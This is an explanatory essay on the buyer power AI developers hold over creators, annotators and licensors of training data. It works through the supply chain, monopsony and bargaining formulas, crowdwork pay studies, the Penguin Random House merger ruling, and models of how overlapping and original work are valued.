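# The bargaining power of creators, annotators and licensors as AI developers integrate vertically

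## Who supplies human data to AI developers, and what buyer power means

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and test their models on human data, meaning material that people made. It includes books, news articles, photographs and forum posts, as well as work people do to order, such as writing sample answers, choosing the better of two replies or drawing up grading criteria. Three groups supply it. Creators make the original works. Annotators label, rate, write or grade material for pay, usually through a data vendor, a firm that recruits them and sells their work. Licensors are the publishers, platforms and other rights holders that sell permission to use content.

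A fairly small number of developers buy human data, and some of them now own part of their supply. Economists have long studied how wages and farm prices change when sellers have few buyers, and the same analysis applies to human data. Unlike sellers of cattle or coal, annotators are partly selling their opinion of what a good answer looks like, and models learn from that opinion.

### One model, from crawl to answer

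GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI put on the European market on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is thin, but has enough detail to trace the stages. It names no licensor, vendor or price, and the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, graded it C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness in *GPAI Training Transparency*.

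In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict what comes next, so nobody has to label anything. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words), more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. Some of the text comes from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and some from OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot. Creators supply most of this material, and developers can copy open web pages without buying anything. When OpenAI makes deals over published work, it wants something a crawler cannot fetch. Asked on the form whether it had signed commercial licences, the company ticked "Other" and described partnerships that may cover the right to display a partner's content, or access to unpublished archives and metadata. It added that it does not pursue partnerships solely for publicly available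 data. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Anthropic answered yes to the same question about Claude Opus 5 and also listed physical texts it had acquired.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers next train it on prompts paired with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. At this point they start paying for labour. OpenAI writes that its vendors create data for it, and that it worked with "experienced professionals" on examples of real office work, but it does not disclose how many examples. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the data used for an open model, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused that recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for this step. Relatively few people wrote answers for it by hand. OpenAssistant, a collection made by volunteers, contributes 7,132 examples, while 302,406 come from WildChat, a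 record of conversations between people and a chatbot.

The next type, preference data, records which of several model answers a person judged better. An annotator reads two replies to the same prompt and picks one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model to predict which answer people would favour, then uses that model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored behaviour more likely. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and adjusts the original model on the pairs themselves. Anthropic hires workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" through data work platforms, according to a passage from its Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies.

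A rubric, a written list of criteria for grading a model's answer, takes more work to supply because experts have to decide in advance what a good answer contains. For HealthBench, a test of medical advice, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes how to turn a rubric into a training signal. Each criterion has a weight, a grader marks whether the answer meets it, and the reward combines the weighted marks. If three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and an answer meets the first and last, it earns 7 out of 10. With a single criterion, the method reduces to checking an answer against a known correct one, as in arithmetic.

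In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed model-written legal work using both rubrics and pairwise choices, on 30 tasks where the researchers had deliberately produced three levels of quality. Pairwise choices recovered the intended order far better (a rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for rubrics) and took less than half the time, though the study covered only one field and one set of rubrics. But a rubric is commercially attractive because the buyer can reuse it. Once the experts have written it, a model can apply it to any number of further answers without another payment to them.

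In AI feedback, a model rates another model's answers instead of a person doing so. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model receives a question, an answer and one criterion, and judges whether the answer meets the criterion. The researchers scored these judgments against those of a larger model, GPT-4o, rather than against labels from human annotators.

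Finally, when the finished model answers a question, the system around it may search for current pages and feed passages to the model as it writes. A developer that wants to use a newspaper's articles this way can buy an answer-time licence, which covers retrieving and using content to answer questions and is separate from permission to train on it. OpenAI's display rights are an example. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, observes that deals frequently bundle training, fine-tuning and retrieval in one contract, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what each use is worth. Users also supply data, since OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless they opt out.

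### What each group can withhold

A creator can withhold little besides future work. Blocking GPTBot, OpenAI's web crawler, stops it from doing any further copying. OpenAI says it also applies these opt-outs to public web datasets where it can match them to a site, so blocking may keep some older pages out of the next model. But blocking does not undo the training of earlier models, and a site's crawler instructions do not cover copies that other people have posted elsewhere.

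An annotator can withhold labour, but an hour not sold today cannot be sold later, and refusing work hurts the buyer only if the vendor cannot find someone else.

Licensors control legal permission to use data and access to it, such as access to an archive or a live feed. They can also license the same archive to several buyers, an advantage annotators lack. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) call data nonrival because one firm's use leaves as much for the next, and they find that most licences are non-exclusive. The people who wrote the archived material often have no part in the sale.

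### The supply chain and its middlemen

Published work typically passes from the author to a publisher or platform, then to the developer. The publisher or platform takes a share of the developer's payment, and sometimes keeps all of it. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas tabulate, 7 pay the original creator; News Corp's journalists and Reddit's users are among those who get nothing directly. The ratio is rough, since the 24 include corporate acquisitions, a court settlement and some deals with unclear terms. Still, it is plausible that most deals don't pay creators directly, because a single author is too small for a developer to bother negotiating with.

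Annotation passes from worker to vendor to developer, often with a subcontractor or a work platform in between. For expert work, the vendor usually bills an hourly rate plus its own charge. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe vendors that contract with lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade model answers. On platforms that pay by the task, the operator typically keeps a percentage and seldom tells workers how large it is, according to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*. Workers may not know who the buyer is, either. Kenyan annotators on Remotasks did not know that the site belonged to Scale AI, a vendor to OpenAI and Meta. AWU-CWA and TechEquity, a union and a labour research group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and found that they too worked through similar chains of contractors.

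The Dutch research organisation SOMO counted at least 30 firms supplying data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, with 18 serving Amazon alone. Tech Policy Press reported from SOMO's investigation that one technology company accounted for 48 percent of a single vendor's profits. The technology companies do not depend on any particular vendor. A vendor may therefore face a powerful buyer while also being a powerful buyer of its annotators' work, so low annotator pay does not show whether the vendor or the technology company kept the difference.

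### Buyer power in plain terms

Monopsony is a market in which one buyer can lower the price it pays because sellers have few alternatives. For example, if a town has the only hospital within two hours' drive, a nurse with a house and family there will accept a wage that a nurse in a big city would turn down. A market with a few such buyers is an oligopsony, as when three slaughterhouses buy all the cattle in a region.

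A buyer can have monopsony power even when it has competitors, although the word's Greek root misleadingly means a single buyer. A dozen hospitals in one city can still underpay nurses if changing jobs means losing seniority and shifts that fit around school hours. A buyer's power depends on how many sellers leave when it lowers its price. Supply elasticity measures this as the percentage change in the work or data offered to a buyer when that buyer changes its price by one percent. A café that cuts wages by 1 percent has little power if it loses 5 percent of its staff hours, an elasticity of 5, and considerable power if it loses only 0.5 percent.

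Whether sellers leave depends on their fallback, which is what they get if no agreement is reached. Someone with a dealer's offer of $4,000 for a used car will not sell it to a neighbour for $3,000. The German development agency GIZ (2026) reports that much of the world's data work is done in countries with high youth unemployment and weak labour protection. Workers there have poor fallbacks. Buyers have fallbacks too, and a developer is in a stronger bargaining position if it can use another archive, another vendor or a model's own ratings.

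The markdown is the gap between what a supplier's contribution is worth to the buyer and what the buyer pays. A strawberry picker who adds $20 an hour to a farm's income and earns $15 has a markdown of $5 an hour. Low pay alone does not prove buyer power, because the work may add little or many people may be able and willing to do it. Reports that Kenyan annotators earn under $2 an hour for work that pays Americans $10 or more are a reason to look for a markdown, though differences in local wages could also explain the difference in pay. High pay does not rule out buyer power either, since a specialist who earns $200 an hour may add $400 an hour to the buyer's income.

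The worth of human data is hard to measure. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time in their study at about $48,500, counting $1,000 for each hour from a partner firm and $125 for each hour through Snorkel AI, a data company. These figures don't measure what the lawyers' judgments would earn a developer.

Vertical integration means that one firm owns or controls successive stages of production, like a supermarket chain that buys a dairy. Meta did something similar in June 2025, when it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI. Vertical integration may lead to foreclosure, in which the firm uses its control over one stage to cut rivals off from a supplier, or suppliers off from a buyer. The supermarket could stop its dairy from selling to a rival grocer. It could also stop buying from other dairies nearby, leaving them without an outlet for their milk.

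### Control without ownership

Radsch, who directs the journalism centre at the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against corporate concentration, argues that developers can get much of this control without buying other companies. Radsch distinguishes four kinds of data: what a firm collects from its own users and operations, what it licenses, what it takes from the open web, and what its models generate. A firm can hold stocks of each kind and also control the flow, using contracts, defaults and technical design to decide who gets access and on what terms. As people use its products, they generate new data, which improves the products and attracts more users. Radsch calls this combination "layered data power". The main example is Google, whose search engine, YouTube and AI models each feed the others.

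Radsch finds formal exclusivity "extraordinarily rare" in licensing deals, but lists terms that can have a similar effect. A developer may tie a licence to its partner's cloud service. It may also pay partly in credits for its own products, which are hard for a publisher to give up once it has built them into its operations. Secrecy clauses stop licensors from comparing prices or bargaining together.

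This is a conceptual framework, and it does not estimate how much any of these terms lowers a price. Radsch also concedes that licensed data is unlikely to decide competition between developers as long as it remains non-exclusive, and reports other scholars' view that much proprietary data has substitutes. If one archive can replace another, a new developer is less likely to be shut out of the market for lack of data, but each publisher has less bargaining power.

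The terms of these purchases determine how much of a contribution's worth reaches the person who made it and how much stays with the vendor, the publisher or the developer. They also determine whose judgments enter training. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria had to decide thousands of times whether an answer should reassure a patient or send them to hospital. A developer that recruits through another vendor, or offers a rate that only some doctors will accept, may get different decisions, and one that has a model write the criteria may not consult doctors.

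## How a dominant buyer lowers pay, and the evidence from online work platforms

Companies buy human data in two main ways. A vendor that needs annotators usually posts a rate and takes the qualified people who accept it. A developer that wants a newspaper's archive negotiates with the publisher. Buyer power works differently in the two cases, and economists have a short formula for each.

### When the buyer posts a rate

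Suppose an hour of annotation is worth $60 to a buyer that pays every annotator the same rate. If all the annotators would leave over a few cents, rival buyers would bid the rate up close to $60. Usually some would stay, so the buyer can pay less. It also has a reason to limit hiring, because attracting extra hours means raising the rate for the hours it already buys.

Say the buyer pays $50, gets 100 hours and faces a supply elasticity of 5. Raising pay by 1 percent costs it another 50 cents on each of the 100 hours, or $50. The raise also attracts 5 more hours, each of which brings in about $10 more than it costs, for a gain of about $50. The two amounts cancel, so the buyer can't do better by moving in either direction. In general it stops where pay = e × (value − pay), with e standing for the supply elasticity. Rearranging gives:

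pay = value × e / (1 + e)

| Supply elasticity (e) | Pay per hour | Markdown per hour | Annotator's share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $50 | $10 | 83% |
| 2 | $40 | $20 | 67% |
| 0.5 | $20 | $40 | 33% |
| 0.1 | $5.45 | $54.55 | 9% |

These rates maximize profit for a buyer that knows the elasticity of its labor supply and faces no minimum wage. The calculation also assumes that every hour is worth $60, regardless of who works it or how many hours the buyer already has. Some of these assumptions fail in ways that matter for annotators.

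The elasticity in the formula must also be the one facing a single buyer, which can be very different from the elasticity of a whole market. *Market power and artificial intelligence work on online labour markets* (Duch-Brown, Gomez-Herrera and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates by Azar and other economists, based on applications on CareerBuilder, an American jobs site. The elasticity was about 5.8 for one firm and 0.6 for the market. The firm's figure is higher because workers can go elsewhere when one firm cuts pay, but when every firm does, they have to accept the cut or give up that kind of work. With an elasticity of 5.8, the formula gives workers 85 percent of what they add, and with 0.6 it gives them 38 percent. The lower share is roughly what they could expect if all the employers merged or set pay together.

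### When the two sides negotiate

A licensing deal has no queue of sellers deciding whether to accept a rate. Two parties divide whatever they gain by agreeing. The usual formula, a version of the Nash bargaining solution, is:

price = s + b(V − F − s)

V is the data's value to the buyer, F is the buyer's fallback, s is the supplier's fallback, and b is the supplier's share of the gain, from 0 to 1. With V = 100, F = 20, s = 10 and b = 0.5, the deal creates a gain of 70. The supplier gets its 10 plus half of the 70, so the price is 45. The buyer keeps 55, which is 35 more than its fallback, so each side is 35 better off than without the deal.

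If the developer finds a better substitute and F rises from 20 to 50, the price drops to 30, although the archive is as useful as before. If instead the supplier's fallback rises from 10 to 40, the price rises to 60. If the two fallbacks together exceed V, no price suits both sides and they don't make a deal.

Another developer's offer doesn't always raise s. A novelist can sell the publishing rights in a book only once, so a second publishing house's offer is a fallback if talks with the first fail. But a publisher that licenses its archive non-exclusively can collect one developer's fee whether or not it licenses to the other. Its s depends more on what it would lose by licensing, such as visits from readers who get their answers from a chatbot instead.

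The formula does not explain what determines b. Patience, information and losses from a delay all plausibly affect it, but outsiders can rarely observe them, so it is hard to infer b from a price. A licence fee of 45 could result from an even split, or from a supplier with a good fallback and little skill at bargaining.

### Showing that a buyer has power

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) states in chapter 6 that data workers face a monopsony. It says that many of them depend on a handful of big firms for employment, and that AI companies pay them less than they add to total value. It names Scale AI, Sama, CloudFactory and Appen as examples, and cites a 2023 investigation in Kenya that found some data labellers earning $1.32 to $2.00 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20.

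That evidence is consistent with monopsony but doesn't establish it. The same passage mentions a large global pool of workers, which could explain the low pay by itself. The four companies are also vendors, and their power over annotators is separate from the developers' power over vendors. To show a markdown, the Bank would need to measure what the work is worth or how many workers would leave if one of these firms cut its rates, and the passage includes neither measure.

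The easiest test of buyer power is to count the buyers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) squares each buyer's percentage share of a market and adds the results, so four equal buyers score 2,500 and a single buyer scores 10,000. Duch-Brown and colleagues cite a study of online vacancies in which 60 percent of American labour markets scored above 2,500 and more concentrated markets tended to pay less. Deciding which buyers belong in the market is harder. A Kenyan annotator might also consider call centre work or online transcription, and leaving those employers out of the count will exaggerate the annotation vendors' power.

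*How has labour market power evolved?* (2021), a comparison of Peru and the United States, describes another approach, which compares how much labour adds to output with labour's share of the firm's costs. If 1 percent more staff raises a factory's output by 0.6 percent, under competition labour should account for about 60 percent of costs. A share of 45 percent would suggest that the factory is underpaying. The method needs good data on output, and nobody outside an AI company can say how much better a model gets when the company buys 1 percent more annotation.

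Estimating the supply elasticity avoids that problem, but the result depends heavily on the method. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) brings together earlier reviews of such estimates. Studies that estimate how employment responds to pay have a median elasticity of 1.4, which would give workers 58 percent of the value they add. Studies that estimate how pay responds to employment have a median of around 14, which would give workers 93 percent. Measurement error may explain part of the difference, since errors in measuring pay push the first kind of estimate down and errors in measuring employment push the second kind up. The paper also finds widespread publication bias.

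Ideally a researcher would change pay at random and see who leaves. Few employers would allow that in an office, but anyone can do it on an online work platform.

### Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where buyers, called requesters, post small tasks, such as labelling an image, and pay a fixed reward for each one. Workers choose tasks from a list without applying and can switch to another requester's tasks at any moment. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) found in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* that pay makes surprisingly little difference to how easily requesters find workers, even though workers can switch so freely that low-paying requesters should struggle to find anybody.

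They first used a large set of task listings scraped from the site to see whether better-paid tasks filled up faster. A plain comparison would mislead, because tasks that pay more also tend to be longer or harder. The researchers therefore used a technique called double machine learning. One model predicts a task's reward from its other known features, such as its description, and another uses those features to predict how quickly workers will take it up. Subtracting the predictions from the actual values leaves the parts of the reward and the speed that those features can't explain. The relation between the two remainders gives the elasticity.

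Hidden differences between tasks could still distort that estimate, so the researchers also reanalysed five experiments on the site in which pay was set at random. Because pay was random, hidden differences could not systematically distort the results, but the experiments covered far fewer tasks.

Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1, with little variation between groups. A requester who cuts the reward by 10 percent loses only about 1 percent of the work. By the markdown formula, a requester who made full use of this power would pay about 9 percent of what the work is worth. The two methods are open to different errors, so their agreement is good evidence that the elasticity is this low.

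An older study of the site, Horton and Chilton's *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (2010), found a higher elasticity. It estimated workers' reservation wages, the lowest pay at which each would accept a task. The median was $1.38 an hour, and the elasticity at that wage was 0.43, which would give workers 30 percent of the value. The two studies' elasticities measure somewhat different things, because Horton and Chilton modelled whether people are willing to do a task at all. Some of their subjects also seemed to work towards an earnings target. Someone who stops after making $5 will do fewer tasks when each one pays more, which makes supply less responsive.

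It is less clear why workers don't leave. Kingsley, Gray and Suri emphasise imperfections in the market in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*. Workers can't respond to a better offer they haven't seen, and they aren't paid for the time they spend finding good tasks among thousands of listings. Tasks also differ in how dull they are and how reliably the requester pays, so a worker may reasonably pass over a task that pays slightly more.

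### How far the result carries

Duch-Brown and colleagues followed the same general approach on PeoplePerHour, a European site for more skilled freelance work, such as design and web development. Workers there bid for projects and can bargain over pay, which Mechanical Turk doesn't allow. Across 428,484 projects posted between late 2014 and late 2016, the elasticity was between 0.06 and 0.15, and it was higher for expert projects. The study measures supply by the number of proposals a project attracts, but a client who needs one web designer has little use for ten more bids. The formula is about hours of work, so the study doesn't show that these freelancers get only 6 to 13 percent of the value they add.

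Two other findings from the study are more useful. Buying on PeoplePerHour was less concentrated than in the American labour markets covered by earlier research, so anyone judging by the number of buyers would have concluded that they had little power. Midway through the period, the site began requiring clients to state whether they wanted entry-level, intermediate or expert workers, and the supply elasticity then fell. A platform's operator can apparently shift power between buyers and workers by changing what it requires clients to specify.

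A low elasticity shows how far requesters could push pay down, but it doesn't show how far they actually do. Good Authority's *Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren't* (2018), an interview with Suresh Naidu, one of the economists behind the Mechanical Turk study, introduces the finding as one in which "workers lose out". That goes a little beyond what the elasticity shows. Requesters don't seem to set pay very precisely, since rewards cluster at round figures such as $1.00 even though workers show no jump in interest at that point.

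Requesters also lose little by paying more than the most profitable rate. If an hour of work is worth $60 to the requester and the elasticity is 0.1, that rate is $5.45. Paying $10 instead attracts about 6 percent more hours and reduces the requester's profit by less than 3 percent. A university researcher who wants to pay fairly, or a company that needs its labels quickly, might easily pay that much. The 9 percent figure is therefore better read as a lower limit on pay than as an estimate of it.

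The experiments on Mechanical Turk measured how workers responded to the pay for a particular task. Over months, workers can warn each other about a bad requester, join another platform or find a different job, so the long-run elasticity is probably higher. None of these platform studies measures this slower kind of choice, which is the kind an annotator makes when choosing between vendors.

Buyers who pay by the hour have another reason to offer more. Kingsley and colleagues note an earlier finding that paying crowdworkers more doesn't improve the quality of their work, but higher pay may still change who accepts the job. Herbst (2026), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, offered online data-entry workers a choice between a standard piece rate and an hourly wage that varied at random. Herbst then raised the wage of some workers who had accepted low offers to match the highest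 offer. These workers now earned the same as those who had accepted the highest offer, but they had agreed to work for less, so any difference in output reflected who had accepted rather than how pay affected effort.

A 10 percent higher offer raised the average productivity of those who took the hourly wage by 0.95 percent of the mean. This small gain matters when labor supply is very inelastic. At an elasticity of 0.1, a 1 percent raise attracts 0.1 percent more hours and also makes each hour worth about 0.1 percent more. Including this second gain roughly doubles the most profitable wage, from 9 to 18 percent of the work's value. At an elasticity of 5, it barely changes that wage. The effect also depends on paying by the hour, since a requester who pays per label loses less by hiring a slow worker.

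Experts are in a different position because many already have a well-paid job. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses data from micro1, a vendor that recruits credentialed professionals to train and evaluate models. In all four fields it covers, these workers earned more per hour than they reported earning in their main job. The premium was 35 to 50 percent for those with the scarcest credentials and hardest tasks, and close to zero for routine work. Having a good job to fall back on evidently sets a minimum for an expert's pay. The premium doesn't show that experts get most of the value, however, and part of it may compensate for the lack of benefits and security.

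### Authors and the Penguin Random House ruling

For creators, some of the most detailed evidence comes from a merger case, *United States v. Bertelsmann* (2022). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stopped Penguin Random House, the largest American book publisher, from buying Simon & Schuster, the third largest, for $2.175 billion. The case concerned what publishers pay authors, whereas most merger cases concern what customers pay.

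The court looked at books that publishers expect to sell well, roughly those with an advance of at least $250,000. An advance is an upfront payment against future royalties, and more than 85 percent of the contracts in this group never pay the author anything beyond it. These books make up only 2 percent of acquisitions but 70 percent of spending on advances. Five publishers bought 91 percent of these books.

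To check that this was a meaningful market, the government's economist, Nicholas Hill, applied the hypothetical monopsonist test. Suppose a single firm bought all these books and cut advances by 5 percent. If enough authors would turn to another outlet to make the cut unprofitable, the market is too narrow and should include that outlet. Hill found that few authors would self-publish instead, and the publishers did not dispute the result.

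The merged company would have had 49 percent of the market. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, would have risen by 891 points to 3,111. The government's guidelines presume harm when a merger raises the HHI by more than 200 points, to above 2,500. Hill also estimated that if Simon & Schuster cut its advances, 42 to 59 percent of the authors who left would go to Penguin Random House (the diversion ratio). The publishers' economist estimated 27 percent, but from a sample of only 22 books.

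Hill then used an auction model to estimate the effect on pay. A winning publisher has to beat the second-highest bid. If the two merging firms would have been the top two bidders, the merger removes the second bid and the winner only has to beat the third. The court heard of one book for which these two publishers, bidding only against each other, had pushed the advance from $6 million to $8 million. On average, the model predicted that advances would fall by about 4 percent for Penguin Random House's authors and 11.5 percent for Simon & Schuster's, or about $44,000 and $105,000. Hill conceded that the model was imprecise, and its prediction can't be checked because the merger never happened. The court treated the model as support for the other evidence.

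About 60 percent of these books sell through negotiation rather than auction. The court expected advances to fall in those sales too, because a negotiating publisher knows that the agent can take the book elsewhere. The bargaining formula gives the same result. With V still at 100, F at 20 and b at 0.5, and a best rival publisher that would pay 40, the author's price is 60. If a merger removes that rival, which never made a bid, and the next one would pay only 30, the price drops to 55.

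The court also found that the big publishers were already coordinating without an explicit agreement. They competed hard on advances but barely on other terms. They had moved from paying advances in two instalments to four, cut e-book royalties from 50 to 25 percent, and refused to buy books without the audio rights. When one agent tried to auction a sought-after book without audio rights, Simon & Schuster declined to bid, and the agent had to restart the auction with those rights included. Anyone comparing only the advances would have missed this. The same could happen with AI licences, where much of the payment may come as credits or through other terms that outsiders don't see.

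The ruling covers a small group of authors with agents and unusually valuable books. A publisher can't get the same novel from anyone else, whereas a developer can usually train a model without any particular author's work. That gives the developer a high F, which keeps the price low even when several developers are buying.

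## Why one creator's work is easy to replace in a training set

A single author is easy to replace because other people have written about the same things. If ten newspapers cover an election, they all report the same candidates, turnout and result. Once a model has trained on nine of them, the tenth adds very little.

### Ten overlapping sources

Suppose n similar sources are together worth 100(1 − 0.5^n) to a developer. Each new source then adds half of the value still missing from 100. The first adds 50, the second 25 and the third 12.5. The tenth adds only about 0.1, although the ten together are worth 99.9.

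If ten publishers negotiate separately and each expects the other nine to sell, each bargains as if it were the tenth to sell. In the bargaining formula, V, the value of the full collection, is 99.9, and F, the developer's fallback without that publisher, is 99.8. A publisher that loses nothing by licensing and gets half of the 0.1 gain receives about 0.05. All ten together receive about 0.5 for a collection worth 99.9. They could threaten the developer with the loss of the whole amount only if they refused together.

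The halving is made up, but real training text does overlap heavily. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained small language models on 100 billion tokens of web text. One model used everything in a public collection. Another left out every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8 percent of the text. The third also left out 1,158 news publishers, roughly another 4 percent. The models' average scores on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning were 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6, respectively.

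One creator's work is easy to replace partly because other sites republish it. In the full collection, 0.35 percent of documents shared a 50-word passage with a New York Times article. After the researchers removed the sites that block crawlers, including the Times's own, 0.27 percent still did.

This experiment removed all the news publishers at once, so it suggests that even a joint refusal by publishers might do little harm to a developer's pretraining. But the models were weak, scoring 32 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would get 25 percent. A stronger model might have shown losses that these could not. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the result holds at larger scale.

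### Two ways to divide the value

Payment by marginal contribution means paying each source the value it adds to all the others. Under this rule, each publisher in the example gets at most 0.1, and the developer keeps nearly all of the value.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, instead sets each source's share of the total at the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the ten sources could arrive. Each source comes first in a tenth of the orders, second in another tenth, and so on, so its average is 99.9 divided by 10, or about 10. That is roughly a hundred times its marginal contribution.

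Both methods would assign 20 to a source that has nothing in common with the others and adds 20 whenever it arrives. They differ only for overlapping work, where the Shapley value gives each supplier credit for the orders in which it would have come early. More overlap still lowers each supplier's Shapley value. An eleventh similar newspaper would raise the total by just 0.05 and cut each one's value to 9.1.

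The Shapley value is a standard of fairness, not a prediction of prices, and a developer has no commercial reason to pay it. It is also very hard to compute, because an exact calculation needs a trained model for every combination of sources. Ten sources form 1,024 combinations, and twenty form over a million. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It trains a small classifier on features of the text, measures how the classifier's performance changes when a source is missing, and scales the result up to the large model. According to the paper, the result may not carry over to a model with a different design, size or task.

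### What other people's data gives away

Overlap can also lower the price people will accept. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, study a platform that buys personal data to predict what its users are like. If two users are very similar and one doesn't much mind selling, that person's data lets the platform predict the other user too. The second user has then already lost most of their privacy, so they have little reason to hold out and accept a low price. The second user's data also reveals the first, so the platform can pay the first user little as well.

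The platform has to compensate each user only for the extra information that the user's data reveals. Suppose both users value their privacy at 1 per unit of information, and the platform values the information equally. A user who sells alone gets 0.50. If both sell and the correlation between them is 0.9, each gets 0.22. The platform then pays 0.44 for two people's data, less than the 0.50 it would pay for one person's.

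Economists call this a data externality, because one person's sale affects others who have no say in it. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, find a similar effect when a data broker buys information from consumers and sells it to a firm that sets prices. The broker pays each consumer only for the harm they suffer from their own disclosure. As the number of consumers grows, each one adds less to the total, and the gap between the data's value and its cost to the broker widens.

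Both models are about the loss of privacy. For a creator, the comparable loss is usually competition from an AI model's output. If a developer has trained on thousands of other detective stories, a crime writer who refuses to license will face that competition anyway. Refusing protects little, so the writer's fallback, s in the bargaining formula, is low. Overlap between works can therefore lower the price in two ways, by raising F and by lowering s. Extending the models from privacy to authorship is plausible, but neither group of economists tests it.

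Having more buyers may not help creators. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not correct low data prices and can make people worse off overall.

### Paying for effort

Personal data exists whether or not anyone buys it, but an article takes work. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, ask how much work creators would do if copyright law required AI firms to pay them. Their model has many creators and one AI firm. Somewhere there is a best answer to a user's question, X, and each creator's work is an imperfect estimate of it:

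work = X + own error + β × shared error

Effort reduces a creator's own error. The shared error comes from a trend or prejudice across the whole field, and β measures how closely a creator follows it. β is near 0 for an original creator and high for a conformist.

The firm first offers each creator a price per unit of effort. The creators then decide how much effort to put in, with each additional unit costing them more than the last. Finally, the firm pays them, combines their work into a single estimate of X, and earns revenue in proportion to the estimate's precision.

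If the firm can take the work for free, nobody in the model makes any effort. This conclusion is too strong, because creators in the model have no other customers. A newspaper with subscribers will keep reporting even if AI companies pay it nothing, though perhaps with fewer reporters.

When the firm has to pay, it underpays for the same reason as a buyer that posts a rate for annotation. It stops buying when another unit of effort is still worth twice the price it pays every creator, which matches the markdown formula for a supply elasticity of 1. The resulting estimate is less precise than the one that would maximize the combined benefit to the firm and the creators.

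Dai and colleagues call their next result the originality penalty. Take one original creator with a β of 0 and 100 conformists with a β of 1, and set both the cost of effort and the variance of the shared error to 1. The model then gives these figures:

| | One original creator | 100 conformists together |
|---|---|---|
| Best level of effort for everyone combined | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Effort the firm buys | 0.50 | 3.05 |
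| Share of the best level | 50% | 76% |
| Precision added | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Payment | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The original creator's effort falls further below its best level than the conformists' effort does. The original creator's work doesn't overlap with anyone else's, so each unit of effort adds the same amount however much the firm has already bought, and the firm cuts its purchase to half the best level. The conformists largely repeat one another, so when the firm buys less from them, the remaining work becomes less redundant and more valuable, and the firm stops cutting sooner. In a very large market of identical conformists, effort would settle at about 79 percent of its best level.

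Replaceable work is still the worst paid in this model. The original creator gets 0.50 per unit of effort and a conformist gets 0.03. As a group, the conformists add more precision than the original creator but earn about a third as much. The "penalty" on originality is a larger loss of work that would have been worth doing. Dai and colleagues also write that the markdown falls most heavily on original creators. That is true of the gap per unit of effort, but the percentage markdown on the last unit is the same for everyone.

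The July 2026 version of *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) attributes the shortfall to buyer power, while correlation between creators determines who bears most of it. The January 2026 draft attributed the shortfall to the correlation itself, on the grounds that a creator who sells their work also sells part of everyone else's, and that more correlation makes the shortfall worse. The later explanation fits the model better because a buyer acting in everyone's interest would also want less redundant work, so low effort from conformists isn't in itself a failure.

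The single-buyer assumption somewhat exaggerates the problem, since most licences are non-exclusive. Measuring originality is a more serious difficulty. The firm in the model knows everyone's β and can pay per unit of effort. Dai and colleagues suggest that buyers can approximate effort with software tests, rubric scores or credentials. These are reasonable ways to judge an annotator who writes code, but they are of little use for an essay or a novel, which has no best answer for comparison.

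### The curse of precision

Dai and colleagues then extend their model to cover changes over time. In this version, creators use AI tools, and conformists rely on them more as the tools improve. Their shared error grows as the AI model becomes more precise, which makes their work overlap even more. Older data gradually loses value, so the firm has to keep buying. It also has to pay everyone the same price, because it can't tell who is original when it buys text in bulk.

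As conformist work accumulates, each additional piece adds almost nothing, so nearly all the value of a purchase comes from the original work in it. If conformists outnumber original creators nine to one, the firm loses money at any price above a tenth of the maximum value of original work. Raising the price to attract original creators doesn't solve this, since Dai and colleagues assume that conformists respond more strongly to higher prices. Original creators who can earn more elsewhere may leave.

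No quantity of conformist text can then replace them. Suppose the shared error starts with a variance of 1 and conformists again have a β of 1. If AI tools had no effect on the error, unlimited conformist text would bring the model's precision close to 1. If the variance instead rises one for one with that precision, the limit is 0.62. Dai and colleagues call this the curse of precision, because a better model makes its own future training data worse. It differs from the better-known problem of models degrading when trained on their own output, because here people keep supplying new work.

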